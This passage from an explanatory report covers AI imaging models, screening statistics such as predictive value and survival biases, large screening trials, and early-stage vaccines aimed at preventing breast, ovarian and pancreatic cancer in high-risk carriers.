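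All of this is hard to correct because there are so few examples. In the study by Wang and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the examinations came from women with a recorded mutation in BRCA1, BRCA2 or either of two other cancer genes. A model could perform badly in such a small group and its overall AUC would barely change.

Mirai's results show how much accuracy can vary between groups of women, but they do not isolate the effect of BRCA mutations. The C-index in this table is similar to the AUC but also accounts for when each cancer appeared.

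| Women tested | Mirai's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early tests in the US, Sweden and Taiwan | C-index 0.76–0.81 |
| Large independent comparison | Five-year AUC 0.67 |
| Chicago group with extra BRCA carriers | Five-year AUC 0.63 or 0.65 |
| Mexico | C-index 0.63 |

The first result comes from *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*. The Chicago study covered 2,043 women and deliberately included more African American women, BRCA carriers and women with benign breast disease than usual. Hall (2023), in *Mammography-Based Deep Learning Model May Help Detect Precancerous Changes in High-Risk Women*, gives its result as 0.63, while Community Jameel's *Mammography-based deep learning model may help detect precancerous changes in high-risk women* gives 0.65. The BRCA carriers may not explain the low figure, because Mirai did no better in Mexico, in a group that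 researchers had not selected for BRCA mutations. There, *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found a C-index of 0.63 on one make of machine and 0.55 on another, though with only 76 cancers, that gap could be due to chance.

One remedy is to train a network on a large general collection of scans and then adjust it with a smaller number of carriers' scans. Hirsch and colleagues did something similar when they adapted a model already trained on breast MRI. Researchers would still need scans from enough other carriers, preferably at several hospitals, to test the adjusted network.

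### MRI for iron in the fallopian tubes

Doctors use existing ovarian scans to look for a mass. *Role of Imaging Techniques in Ovarian Cancer Diagnosis*, by D'Amario, Ambrosini and colleagues, explains that ultrasound can be inconclusive when a mass is hard to classify, and that MRI with an injected contrast agent distinguishes benign from malignant tumors well. In an international study led by the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, AI models outperformed human experts at identifying ovarian cancer on ultrasound images, according to The ASCO Post. None of this helps with a STIC, which is too small and thin to form a mass, so ultrasound and standard MRI would normally show nothing unusual.

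A team led by Moti Freiman of the Technion, a university in Israel, is working with researchers at Penn and the University of Chicago on an MRI method to detect raised iron levels in the fallopian tubes. The Technion describes these raised levels as an early marker of high-grade serous carcinoma. The project won its Gray Foundation grant in June 2026 and has not yet reported results.

The method depends on how quickly the MRI signal fades. After the scanner sends a radio pulse into the body, the returning signal, S, weakens over time, t:

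S(t) = S₀ · e^(−t/T2*)

S₀ is the starting strength, and T2* is a time that depends on the tissue. Iron disturbs the magnetic field around it, which shortens T2* and makes the area look dark. In a hypothetical example, tissue with a T2* of 30 milliseconds would keep 73% of its signal after 9.4 milliseconds, while iron-rich tissue with a T2* of 10 milliseconds would keep 39%. The team can calculate T2* at each point by measuring the signal at several times, then make a map.

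In a living person, one point on the image may contain blood, fluid and several kinds of cell, each producing a signal that decays at its own rate. In a scan of a healthy volunteer, the Technion researchers split a related signal into short, medium and long components. Different mixtures can fit the same noisy measurements almost equally well, so telling them apart is a plausible use of AI. Technion says only that Freiman's algorithms will look for patterns that conventional analysis would miss.

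The evidence so far is thin. Technion has published images of two surgically removed fallopian tubes, a normal one from one patient and one from another patient who had ovarian cancer. In the second, the dark areas matched iron deposits shown by a chemical stain. This suggests that the scan can detect iron, but not that iron appears before cancer. The woman had also had chemotherapy, which might have affected the tissue. Menstrual blood, which contains iron, can flow back into the tubes, so the team will need to show that its signal doesn't just come from normal bleeding.

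Those images came from a rare and expensive 7-tesla scanner. They show details of about 0.2 millimeters, which is fine enough to resolve the width of a STIC but not its thickness. The method will therefore probably work only if iron collects across a larger area. The Penn and Technion researchers want to get the same information from the 3-tesla scanners that many hospitals have. That will be harder because a weaker magnet gives a weaker signal and iron darkens the image less. Breathing and movement of the bowel will also blur scans of living patients.

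ynet Global's *Israeli-led team wins grant to develop AI MRI for early ovarian cancer* (2026) reports that Penn will scan cancerous ovaries after surgery, while the Technion will scan healthy volunteers. Chicago will help design an affordable screening program. Neither set of scans would test the central claim, which requires tubes with a STIC but no cancer. Preventive operations on carriers could supply some, but only up to 3% of those on high-risk women reveal a STIC, so researchers might have to scan more than 1,000 women before surgery to include 30 with one.

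### CT scans before pancreatic cancer

Doctors often take CT scans of the abdomen for unrelated reasons, so researchers can study images of the pancreas from months or years before a cancer diagnosis. In a 2022 study, Mukherjee and colleagues used scans taken 3 to 36 months before diagnosis. They measured the texture and brightness of each pancreas, then trained a model to find the boundary that best separated future patients from matched controls. Its AUC was 0.98, according to *Personalized Medical Approach in Gastrointestinal Surgical Oncology*. *Challenges of early detection of pancreatic cancer* reports that the model correctly classified 95% of the scans from future patients and 90% of the others, outperforming two radiologists.

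An AUC of 0.98 is very high, but it was calculated from a mix of scans taken three months before diagnosis and scans taken three years before. A small tumor may already have been present in many of the scans taken closer to diagnosis. Even a 10% false alarm rate would be a serious problem for carriers, because most of them will never have pancreatic cancer.

*Accelerated Pancreatic Volume Loss as a Potential Pre-Diagnostic Imaging Biomarker* (2026) used AI for a simpler measurement, the volume of the pancreas. The software outlined the organ on successive CT scans of 40 people who later developed pancreatic cancer and 61 who did not. The pancreas shrank faster in the people who developed cancer. The researchers could detect this difference more than a year before diagnosis, and diabetes did not explain it.

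Tissue from a partly overlapping group showed immune activity and scarring-type changes next to both advanced PanIN, the microscopic precursor lesion, and invasive cancer, so shrinkage plausibly begins before cancer does. But the researchers did not match individual patients' scans to their tissue, so a hidden tumor could equally have caused the shrinkage.

Neither result can be applied directly to carriers. Carriers who have pancreatic screening usually get MRI or endoscopic ultrasound, so researchers would have to adapt the texture model to a different kind of image. Pancreas volume may be easier to transfer, because MRI can measure it too and yearly scans would provide the repeated measurements it requires.

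### Carbon-13 imaging

Some of Penn's new imaging research does not depend on AI. The Basser Center for BRCA has funded a pilot study by Christine Edmonds of hyperpolarized carbon-13 MRI in BRCA1 carriers. The study aims to improve early diagnosis of breast cancer and to examine changes in how carriers' tissue uses energy. The center has not posted results.

Ordinary MRI detects hydrogen, mostly in water and fat. Carbon-13, a slightly heavier form of carbon, normally gives a signal too weak to be useful. Hyperpolarization uses a strong magnet, microwaves and a temperature near absolute zero to line up many more carbon nuclei than usual, which strengthens the signal more than 10,000 times. Researchers then quickly warm the substance, inject it and scan within a minute or two, before the signal fades.

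The substance is usually pyruvate, which cells make when they break down sugar. Many tumors turn more of it into lactate than healthy tissue does. Carbon-13 gives off a signal at a slightly different frequency in each molecule, so the scanner can map where the conversion happens. In principle, this could reveal abnormal cells before they form a recognizable lump. However, the images are much coarser than those from ordinary MRI, and a tiny lesion might convert too little pyruvate to stand out. The method may be better suited to showing whether a carrier's breast tissue as a whole behaves differently, which would help settle whether one faulty copy of BRCA1 already changes healthy cells.

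## False alarms, missed cancers and proof of benefit

A carrier who gets a warning from a blood test or a scan will want to know how likely it is that she has cancer. The test's sensitivity and specificity can't tell her on their own, because the answer also depends on how common the cancer is among the women who take the test. She needs the positive predictive value, the share of people flagged by a test who have the disease:

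positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Here p is the share of people tested who have the disease. For a yearly test, p is roughly the yearly incidence, the share who develop the disease in a year.

Suppose 10,000 carriers take a test for ovarian cancer with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, and 1% of them develop the disease that year. The test flags 70 of the 100 women with cancer. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, or 99 women. Of the 169 women with a positive result, 70 have cancer, so the test's positive predictive value is 41%.

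An incidence of 1% is too high for most carriers. The ASCO Post describes a study of 5,066 carriers, mostly from Britain, the Netherlands and France, in which 109 developed ovarian cancer over a median of five years, or roughly 0.4% a year. The disease is much rarer in other women. *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) reports a rate of 0.065% a year among unscreened women in the UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS), who were 50 to 74 when they joined. The table applies the same test to 100,000 women at each level of risk.

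| Women tested | Yearly incidence | Cancers | Cancers flagged | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers, assumed incidence | 1% | 1,000 | 700 | 990 | 41% |
| Carriers, incidence in the study | 0.4% | 400 | 280 | 996 | 22% |
| Older women at ordinary risk | 0.065% | 65 | 46 | 999 | 4% |

Testing produces about as many false alarms in carriers as in other women, but it finds more cancers in carriers. At the measured rates, there are between three and four false alarms for each cancer found in carriers, compared with about 22 in other women, which makes carriers the easier group to test.

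Risk also varies among carriers. In the same study, ovarian cancer was 3.6 times as common in BRCA1 carriers as in BRCA2 carriers and peaked between ages 61 and 70, according to NEJM Journal Watch. *Age-specific breast and ovarian cancer risks*, which covers 572 Asian families, estimates that the yearly incidence in BRCA2 carriers rises from 0.2% at 60 to 1.1% at 80. At those rates, the predictive value of the test in this example would rise from 12% to 44%. A positive result would therefore be least reliable in younger women, who have the most to gain from postponing surgery.

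Real screening shows the same pattern. In *Evidence of Stage Shift in Women Diagnosed With Ovarian Cancer* (2017), Rosenthal, Fraser and colleagues gave CA-125 tests every four months to British women with a high inherited risk. The predictive value was 42.9% in BRCA carriers and 7.7% in women whose mutation status was unknown.

Small losses of specificity greatly reduce a test's predictive value. If DELFI-Pro's true specificity were 89%, the lowest level compatible with its small validation group, and its sensitivity were 70%, its predictive value in carriers at 0.4% risk would be between 2% and 3%.

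Published predictive values can also mislead, because researchers often test groups in which cancer is unusually common. Liu and colleagues report values of 88–91% for their combined test in women with an ovarian mass, about half of whom had cancer, and warn against treating these as estimates for ordinary practice. If the test had the same sensitivity and specificity in carriers without a mass, its predictive value would be about 3–4%.

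Screening tends to look better in the first round than in later ones. In *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026) report that the predictive value of Galleri, a blood test for many cancers at once, fell from 58.0% in the first yearly round to 50.4% in the second and 45.8% in the third. The first round picks up cancers that built up unnoticed over several years, so a study that tests people only once will probably overstate how well the test would do in a regular program.

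The chance of a false alarm also rises with repeated testing. If a test has a specificity of 99% and its errors are independent, a healthy woman who takes it every four months for ten years has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, fewer women would be affected because some would have repeated false alarms, for instance when a harmless growth keeps their CA-125 high.

### After a positive result

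A doctor can usually check a suspicious mammogram with a needle biopsy, but checking a suspicious finding in the ovaries or fallopian tubes usually means removing them. *Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial* (2016) reports that 488 women in UKCTOCS had an operation after blood-test screening and turned out to have normal ovaries or a benign growth, as did 1,634 women in the equally large ultrasound group. There were about two such operations for each cancer found through blood tests and ten for each found through ultrasound. Around 3% of the operations led to complications.

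Rosenthal and colleagues argue that predictive value matters less in carriers, because guidelines already recommend the operation. That is reasonable for a woman of 42 who has finished having children. But a woman of 30 who hoped to wait could lose her fertility and go through menopause because of a false alarm from a test meant to spare her early surgery.

A scan may not show whether an abnormal test result is a false alarm. In the same study, ultrasound was normal for 5 of the 12 cancers that screening found after a woman's first round of tests. The median time from the abnormal test to diagnosis was 82 days, partly because clear scans gave false reassurance and some women were reluctant to have surgery. Sideris, Menon and Manchanda (2024), in *Screening and prevention of ovarian cancer*, conclude that doctors will need to operate on the basis of an abnormal screening result even when a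 scan shows nothing. This would apply even more to a lesion as small as a STIC. An interception test would therefore need a high predictive value of its own, because doctors have no good second test to rule out false alarms.

Missed cancers are harder to notice than false alarms. In the example with 100,000 carriers and an incidence of 0.4%, the test misses 120 of the 400 cancers, yet its negative predictive value, the share of women with a negative result who are free of the disease, is 99.9%. Before the test, 99.6% of the women were already free of it. Galleri's negative predictive value was 98.9%, even though it missed 2,114 of the 3,051 cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year of a test. A carrier who puts off surgery because of a negative result may be relying on a number that mostly reflects how rare the disease is in any one year.

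### Why longer survival can mislead

Even when a test finds cancers early, patients may not live longer. Researchers often measure survival from the date of diagnosis, and screening can improve that figure in three ways without preventing any deaths.

**Lead-time bias** makes survival look longer when a cancer is diagnosed earlier, even if the patient lives no longer. Suppose a woman's cancer would cause symptoms at 60 and kill her at 63. If a test detects it at 57 and she still dies at 63, her survival after diagnosis doubles from three years to six, and she counts as a five-year survivor.

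**Length bias** arises because tests have more time to find slow-growing cancers before they cause symptoms. Suppose 100 fast cancers and 100 slow ones become detectable each year. The fast ones cause symptoms after six months and the slow ones after four years. On any given day, about 50 fast and 400 slow cancers are detectable but not yet causing symptoms, so 89% of the cancers that a single round of testing could find are slow. If every patient with a slow cancer survives and every patient with a fast one dies, survival will be 89% among those found by screening and 50% among patients overall, even if early treatment makes no difference.

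**Overdiagnosis** means finding a cancer or precursor lesion that would never have caused harm. Suppose ten women in an unscreened group develop cancer and five die, a survival rate of 50%. With screening, doctors find the same ten cancers and ten harmless ones. Five women still die, but the survival rate is now 75%, and ten women have had treatment they did not need. Interception is especially prone to overdiagnosis because it targets precursor lesions.

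A randomized trial can avoid all three problems by counting deaths among everyone in each group from the day they joined. A change in the date of diagnosis doesn't affect that count, and harmless cancers add nothing to it.

### UKCTOCS

UKCTOCS, the largest such trial for ovarian cancer, enrolled 202,638 postmenopausal women in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between 2001 and 2005. The researchers excluded women with a raised family risk. They randomly assigned half of the participants to no screening, a quarter to a yearly CA-125 test and a quarter to a yearly ultrasound.

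In the blood-test group, software compared each woman's CA-125 level with her earlier results instead of using one cutoff for everyone. Women whose levels rose had another blood test, an ultrasound or both. Screening continued until the end of 2011, and the researchers followed the women until June 2020, a median of 16.3 years after they joined.

| | Blood test | Ultrasound | No screening |
|---|---|---|---|
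| Women analyzed | 50,625 | 50,623 | 101,314 |
| Ovarian and tubal cancers | 522 | 517 | 1,016 |
| Share at stage I or II | 38% | 30% | 28% |
| Share at stage III or IV | 61% | 69% | 71% |
| Deaths from these cancers | 296 (0.58%) | 291 (0.57%) | 619 (0.61%) |

Blood testing found cancers earlier. Compared with no screening, the rate of stage I cancer was 47% higher and the rate of stage IV cancer 25% lower. But the death rate was only 4% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 17% fewer deaths to 10% more, so a modest benefit is still possible. For ultrasound, the death rate was 6% lower, with similar uncertainty.

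The results by stage help explain why earlier diagnosis saved few lives, if any. Blood testing reduced the combined number of stage III and IV cancers by only about 10%. Moving a cancer from stage IV to stage III would also have helped little, since 77% of unscreened women with stage III disease died of it, compared with 84% at stage IV. Among women diagnosed at stage I, 15% died in the blood-test group, compared with 9% in the unscreened group. Menon and colleagues think many of the cancers found earlier were aggressive from the start and that the treatments of the time could not cure them. Overdiagnosis is a less likely explanation, because cancer rates were similar in all three groups.

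An earlier report, published in 2016 after a median follow-up of 11 years, was more hopeful. It estimated 15% fewer deaths with blood testing, though this was not statistically significant, and one death prevented for every 641 women screened. The researchers thought longer follow-up might confirm the benefit, but from 2015 to 2020 the death rate was slightly higher in the blood-test group than in the unscreened group. Even death counts can therefore be misleading if researchers make them too soon.

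A US trial of 78,216 women also found no benefit. According to Sideris and colleagues, 118 women in the screened group died of ovarian cancer, compared with 100 in the other group. Neither trial directly shows how screening would affect carriers, whose cancers tend to respond better to treatment.

### Frequent CA-125 tests in high-risk women

The best evidence in women at high risk comes from the two-part UK Familial Ovarian Cancer Screening Study. In the first part, 3,563 women had a yearly CA-125 test and ultrasound, and 69% of the cancers that screening found were already at stage III or IV. In the second part, Rosenthal and colleagues tested 4,348 women, many of them from the first part, every four months between 2007 and 2012, using the same kind of software as UKCTOCS.

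The women had an estimated lifetime ovarian cancer risk of at least 10%, but only 21% were known to carry a mutation. Sideris and colleagues write in their review that 84% were BRCA carriers. This appears to be a mistake, because 84% is the share of the cancers that occurred in mutation carriers.

Doctors diagnosed 19 cancers within a year of the woman's last test. Seven of these (37%) were at stage IIIb or IV, meaning the disease had visibly spread in the abdomen or beyond. Another 18 women developed cancer more than a year after they stopped screening, and 17 of them (94%) had stage IIIb or IV disease. One of the first 19 women needed chemotherapy before surgery, compared with eight of the other 18.

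This is encouraging, but screening explains only part of it. Preventive surgery revealed 6 of the 19 cancers, and 5 of those 6 were at stage I or II. Of the 13 cancers that screening found, 5 (38%) were that early. This is not much better than the 31% in the first part of the study, and with so few cancers the difference could be due to chance.

False alarms were also common. Of the 162 women who had surgery because of their results, 149 did not have invasive cancer. The study's overall predictive value is 10.8% on the assumption that screening would have found five of the six hidden cancers if the women had waited, and 8% without that assumption.

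US researchers tested 3,692 high-risk women every three months and found three of six new cancers at stage I or II. This study and the British ones, including the ALDO project in carriers, had no randomly assigned group without screening, so they cannot show whether frequent testing saves lives.

### NHS-Galleri

The latest large trial, NHS-Galleri, evaluated a much newer kind of blood test. Galleri examines the chemical tags on cell-free DNA for patterns typical of cancer and predicts where in the body the cancer began. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results. In the trial, 142,250 people in England, aged 50 to 77 when invited, gave blood at up to three yearly visits. The laboratory tested the samples from half of them and stored the rest. GRAIL, which makes the test, funded the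 trial and led its design and analysis.

The trial missed its main goal, which was to reduce the rate of stage III and IV cancers of 12 types, including ovarian and pancreatic cancer. The researchers had expected a fall of about 20%, but 706 people in the tested group had such a cancer, compared with 688 in the other group. The rate was 3% higher in the tested group, with a margin of error from 8% lower to 14% higher.

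Stage IV cancers were 14% less common in the tested group, but an increase in stage III cancers offset this. Testing may have found some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV, which could help some patients. It may also have found stage III cancers while similar ones in the other group remained undiagnosed, in which case the gap in stage III cases should narrow with time.

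Sasieni and colleagues point out that the results improved with each round. The rate of late-stage cancer was 19% higher with testing in the first round, 5% lower in the second and 12% lower in the third. Some of that improvement would occur even if testing did no good, because a cancer whose diagnosis the test brought forward into the first round cannot be counted in a later one. All three figures are also uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect.

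The tested group had 237 more cancer diagnoses in total, and the researchers cannot yet tell how many were early diagnoses and how many overdiagnoses. They will compare cancer deaths three and six years after the last visit, but the trial was too small to show a difference reliably. According to Levin-Scherz's *Grail multicancer early detection test* (2026), an editorial published with the results concluded that the test was not ready for population-wide screening. In November 2026 the British government announced another trial, with tens of thousands of patients, in the Department of Health and Social Care's *New NHS blood test trial to help spot cancers earlier* (2026).

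### Whether earlier diagnosis is enough

Carriers have good reasons to want a test before it is proven to save lives. The UKCTOCS trial took nearly two decades, and treatment improved so much in that time that the result may not apply fully to patients today. Some women will keep their ovaries whatever their doctors advise, and their alternative to testing is waiting for symptoms. An earlier diagnosis can also mean simpler surgery, which is worthwhile even if it doesn't lengthen life.

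A large drop in late-stage cancers can be a fair guide to whether screening reduces deaths. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis of breast screening trials in which breast cancer deaths did not fall when late-stage cancers fell by less than 10%, but fell by an average of 28% when late-stage cancers fell by at least 20%. The number of late-stage cancers in the whole group is a more useful measure than the percentage of cancers found early, which can rise just because a test finds more harmless ones.

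Ovarian cancer screening has led to earlier diagnoses without clearly reducing deaths. If the same happened in carriers, some who had put off surgery because of the test could die as a result.

The standard of proof should therefore depend on what the test would replace. For a carrier who has decided to delay surgery, evidence of earlier diagnosis is enough to justify offering frequent CA-125 tests, as long as she understands their limits. Both Rosenthal and colleagues and Sideris and colleagues accept this use but reject testing as an alternative to surgery. A test meant to replace surgery would need evidence of its effect on deaths.

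### A trial in carriers

A standard formula gives the number of deaths that a trial with two equal groups needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

deaths needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²

Here r is the death rate with screening divided by the rate without it. If screening cut deaths by 30%, r would be 0.7 and the trial would need about 247 deaths from ovarian cancer.

At an incidence of 0.4% a year, 40 of every 1,000 unscreened carriers would develop the disease in ten years. In UKCTOCS, 60% of unscreened women with the disease died of it. Carriers tend to survive longer, so this estimate assumes that half would die. That gives 20 deaths per 1,000 carriers without screening and 14 with it, an average of 17 across the two groups. At those rates, the trial would need about 14,500 carriers.

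| Main outcome | Reduction from screening | Events needed | Carriers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer deaths | 30% | 247 | about 14,500 |
| Ovarian cancer deaths | 50% | 65 | about 4,400 |
| Stage III and IV cancers | 30% | 247 | about 10,000 |

These rough estimates assume that every woman keeps her ovaries for ten years. Guidelines advise most carriers to have them removed by 45, and if surgery halved the time at risk, the trial would need twice as many women. By comparison, the UK familial study recruited at 42 centers and had 924 known mutation carriers. Using late-stage cancer as the main outcome would bring results sooner, but would reduce the number of women needed by only about a third.

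The trial would also be long. Among unscreened women in UKCTOCS who died of ovarian cancer, the median time from joining to death was more than eight years, so a sensible minimum would be ten years of testing and five more of follow-up. If recruitment began in 2027 and took three years, results would arrive around 2045.

Menon and colleagues doubt that such a trial will ever take place. Rosenthal and colleagues report that high-risk women and their doctors are thought unlikely to accept random assignment to no screening. This objection is weaker in Australia, where official advice is against ovarian screening even for high-risk women, so the unscreened group would receive normal care.

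A test that found precursor lesions might need a smaller trial, because researchers could count invasive cancers instead of deaths. If the test halved the number of cancers, about 2,200 carriers followed for ten years would be enough. But the researchers would also have to count operations. If a worthless test wrongly flagged 5% of women each year, about 40% of them would have surgery within ten years, and removing their healthy ovaries and tubes would prevent many cancers.

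## Vaccines and drugs given before cancer appears

A test that found a precursor lesion would help a carrier most if doctors could clear the lesion without removing the organ. Researchers at Penn and elsewhere are trying to do this with vaccines, which direct the immune system against abnormal cells, and with drugs that kill those cells or slow their growth. Such treatments might work without a test, because they travel through the body and can reach lesions that no scan shows. But doctors would then be treating many people who would never have developed cancer, so side effects would have to be minimal.

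### How a telomerase vaccine works

Penn's vaccine for carriers mainly targets telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the ends of chromosomes. These ends get shorter each time a cell divides, and when they become too short, the cell stops dividing or dies. Most adult cells make little or no telomerase. But cancer cells have to keep dividing, and the Basser Center for BRCA estimates that telomerase plays a role in 95% of human cancers.

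The vaccine consists of small rings of DNA, called plasmids, that carry the code for telomerase. A doctor injects them into a muscle, and a device passes short electrical pulses through the same spot. This step, called electroporation, briefly opens pores in the muscle cells so that more DNA gets in. The cells then use the code to make the protein.

Dendritic cells pick up some of this protein, cut it into fragments and display them to T cells in a lymph node. A T cell whose receptor fits one of the fragments multiplies, and its descendants spread through the body. Nearly all cells display fragments of the proteins they make, so an abnormal cell that has switched on telomerase should have the same fragments on its surface. Killer T cells that recognize those fragments can destroy the cell.

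Telomerase is a difficult target because it is a normal human protein. The body eliminates most T cells that react strongly to its own proteins, so the remaining ones may respond only weakly. Some healthy cells, including blood stem cells, also make telomerase, and a strong response could harm them. The 95% figure is for cancers, but the vaccine can intercept a cancer only if the precursor lesion's cells already make telomerase.

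### Penn's vaccine trial in carriers

Susan Domchek's trial of the vaccine, INO-5401, began in April 2021. According to its registry entry, the National Cancer Institute's *Vaccine Therapy (INO-5401 with or without INO-9012) Followed by Electroporation*, the vaccine carries the code for telomerase and two other proteins common in cancers, PSMA and WT1. In the entry's summary, these two are misspelled as PMSA and WNT1, which is a different gene. The summary also describes an electrode placed in a tumor, but the healthy participants have no tumor and the injection goes into a muscle.

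Some participants also receive INO-9012, a plasmid that encodes interleukin-12 (IL-12), a signal that strengthens T-cell responses. All participants can receive up to four doses, 28 days apart, and then have a checkup every 16 weeks for up to two years.

The trial mainly tests whether the vaccine is safe. The researchers will also look for immune responses in participants' blood and, if a participant later has preventive surgery, in the removed breast, ovarian or fallopian tube tissue. A blood sample can show that the vaccine has produced T cells against telomerase, but the researchers need tissue to see whether those T cells reach the organs where cancer is likely to start.

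The center's latest report to donors describes 28 healthy carriers and 16 carriers who had already had cancer. They make up all 44 people in the registered trial, according to PlainTrial's *INO 5401 Vaccination in BRCA1/2 Mutation Carriers*. Enrollment ended in 2025, and Domchek's team planned to monitor the participants for two years. Larvol's *INO-5401*, which tracks trials of the vaccine, shows that the researchers postponed the expected date for their main safety data from December 2025 to December 2026. They expect to finish the trial in March 2027.

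The trial is far too small to show whether the vaccine prevents cancer. In the BOADICEA study, 7% of carriers developed breast cancer within five years, and about 0.4% of carriers develop ovarian cancer each year. At those rates, 28 healthy, unvaccinated women who still had their breasts and ovaries would develop about one cancer in total over two years. The trial also has no unvaccinated group, so the researchers could conclude little from either zero cancers or two.

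The eligibility rules also limit what the trial can show about safety. Women had to be past menopause or to have had surgery such as removal of the uterus, fallopian tubes or ovaries. The trial therefore includes no young women who hope to have children and keep their ovaries for as long as possible, though they would gain more than most from a working vaccine.

Penn's trial builds on a completed one, the National Cancer Institute's *hTERT Immunotherapy Alone or in Combination With IL-12 DNA Followed by Electroporation*. The earlier trial tested two telomerase vaccines, INO-1400 and INO-1401, in people who had no remaining sign of a solid tumor but were at high risk of relapse. Those patients had more reason to accept an experimental vaccine than healthy carriers do.

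### The Immune-Interception Initiative

Penn is also setting up a system to design and compare new vaccines. The institute is giving the Basser Immune-Interception Initiative $5 million over five years, according to the Basser Center for BRCA. This is one of the few amounts Penn has published for the institute's projects. If all of it comes from the Grays' $55 million, it is 9% of the gift.

Penn Medicine's *New frontiers in nipping cancer in the bud*, the full version of the article that Penn Today excerpted in July 2026, describes how the work is divided. Christopher Hunter, an immunologist at Penn's veterinary school, leads the project. Three laboratories work on different parts of a vaccine at the same time:

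- Drew Weissman's laboratory looks for antigens, the proteins that the immune system should learn to attack. Weissman shared the 2023 Nobel Prize for the mRNA research behind the main COVID-19 vaccines.
- Hunter's laboratory looks for adjuvants, which strengthen the immune response or steer it toward the right kind of cell.
- Mohamad-Gabriel Alameh's laboratory develops the tiny fat particles that carry mRNA into cells.

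Promising combinations then go to Robert Vonderheide's laboratory for preclinical testing, while Anthony Phan, a researcher in Hunter's group, measures how strongly they activate the immune system.

The new vaccines will use mRNA instead of DNA. A cell has to get a plasmid into its nucleus and copy it into RNA before it can make the protein, but it can use mRNA as soon as the molecule enters. Weissman said that a new batch of mRNA takes a couple of weeks instead of six months, so the laboratories can try many versions. Their favorite adjuvant is IL-12, the signal that some participants in Domchek's trial receive as DNA. In a 2025 paper, a Penn team showed that adding IL-12 to mRNA vaccines improved the immune response.

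Choosing the antigen may be the hardest part. A cell that loses its second BRCA copy lacks a working BRCA protein, but that loss doesn't necessarily give T cells anything new to recognize. The cell's faulty DNA repair later produces many mutations, but these differ from person to person. Weissman says the team doesn't yet know which antigens are most common across carriers' lesions. One candidate is ORF1p, the protein that Ronny Drapkin's group measures in blood and is also exploring as a vaccine target.

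All the work that Penn described in July 2026 is preclinical. When a vaccine is ready, the Basser Center plans to recruit high-risk volunteers from its patients.

### A vaccine against mutant KRAS

Researchers who study the pancreas have a much clearer target in mutant KRAS. The KRAS gene makes a protein that switches cell growth on and off. Certain mutations keep the protein switched on, so it continues to signal the cell to grow. More than 90% of pancreatic cancers have a KRAS mutation, as do almost all PanINs, the microscopic precursor lesions from which most of these cancers arise. A handful of mutations account for most cases, so one vaccine can cover many people. Healthy cells do not make the mutant protein, so T cells that recognize only the mutant form should not attack them.

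In July 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins published what they believe is the first trial of a KRAS vaccine in people at high risk of pancreatic cancer who had never had the disease. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Experimental KRAS Vaccine Generates Immune Response Against Pancreatic Cancer* (2026) reports that the vaccine was safe and produced lasting immune responses. The 20 participants had an inherited risk and a visible abnormality in the pancreas, typically a small cyst, according to the American Association for Cancer Research. Some had BRCA mutations, and others had mutations in genes such as ATM or CDKN2A.

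The Johns Hopkins vaccine contains pieces of protein instead of DNA. Each piece, called a long peptide, includes one of six common KRAS mutations. A long peptide can work in more people than a short one because it contains several protein fragments, and people's cells differ in which fragments they can display. An adjuvant called poly-ICLC helps set off the immune response.

EMJ's *New Pancreatic Cancer Vaccine Shows Promise in Prevention* reports that T-cell responses to mutant KRAS rose significantly in 18 of the 20 participants. The number of cells releasing interferon-gamma, a sign of an active response, increased by a median of 18.2 times. Half the participants responded to all six mutations, and the researchers could detect T cells induced by the vaccine for up to two years. Side effects were mild or moderate, such as redness at the injection site, tiredness and chills.

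| | Penn's DNA vaccine | Johns Hopkins KRAS vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Telomerase, PSMA and WT1 | Six KRAS mutations |
| Present in healthy cells | Yes, in some | No |
| Participants | 44 BRCA carriers, 16 with past cancer | 20 people with inherited risk and a pancreatic abnormality |
| Follow-up | Up to two years after treatment | Median of 16.5 months |
| Main purpose | Safety | Safety and immune response |
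| Unvaccinated group | None | Compared afterward, not randomized |

None of the vaccinated people developed pancreatic cancer, but the researchers would not have expected any cases. Even at a risk of 1% a year, which would be high, an average of only 0.3 cancers would occur among 20 people followed for 16.5 months.

The cysts shrank or disappeared in 37.5% of the vaccinated patients, compared with 6.8% of a similar unvaccinated group. The researchers planned this comparison after the trial had begun. Nobody had randomly assigned people to the two groups, so differences in the patients, their cysts or the timing of their scans might account for some or all of the gap.

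The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. The medical reference service epocrates reports that cysts vanished in five participants and shrank in three. Those eight people would be 40% of a group of 20, and a higher percentage of any smaller group. With at most 20 participants, only three people out of eight or six out of 16 would give exactly 37.5%, so the comparison must have left out some of the eight, perhaps because their scans did not meet its criteria. In a group this small, two or three people can change the result considerably.

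Even a real effect on cysts would be only indirect evidence about cancer. PanINs do not show up on scans, so the researchers could not tell whether the vaccine cleared any. The Hospitalist reports that it will take "many years" to learn whether vaccination prevents cancer. Larger studies are under way. BioPharm International's *Johns Hopkins-Developed KRAS Vaccine Shows Durable Immune Response* (2026) reports that a company co-founded by two of the researchers has licensed the vaccine.

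Patients who have had pancreatic cancer surgery can provide evidence sooner, because the disease often returns within a few years. *Mutant KRAS vaccine with dual checkpoint blockade in resected pancreatic cancer* tested a peptide vaccine against the same six mutations, combined with two immunotherapy drugs, and found stronger T-cell responses in 11 of 12 patients. Researchers presented phase 2 results for a different KRAS vaccine, ELI-002, in October 2026. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Vaccine Targeting KRAS in Pancreatic Cancer Shows Promise* describes encouraging signs that the vaccine lowers the risk of recurrence "in certain patients", which is weaker than a benefit across the whole trial. A vaccine might work better against precursor lesions, which are less able than established tumors to suppress the immune system.

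### Clearing PanINs in mice

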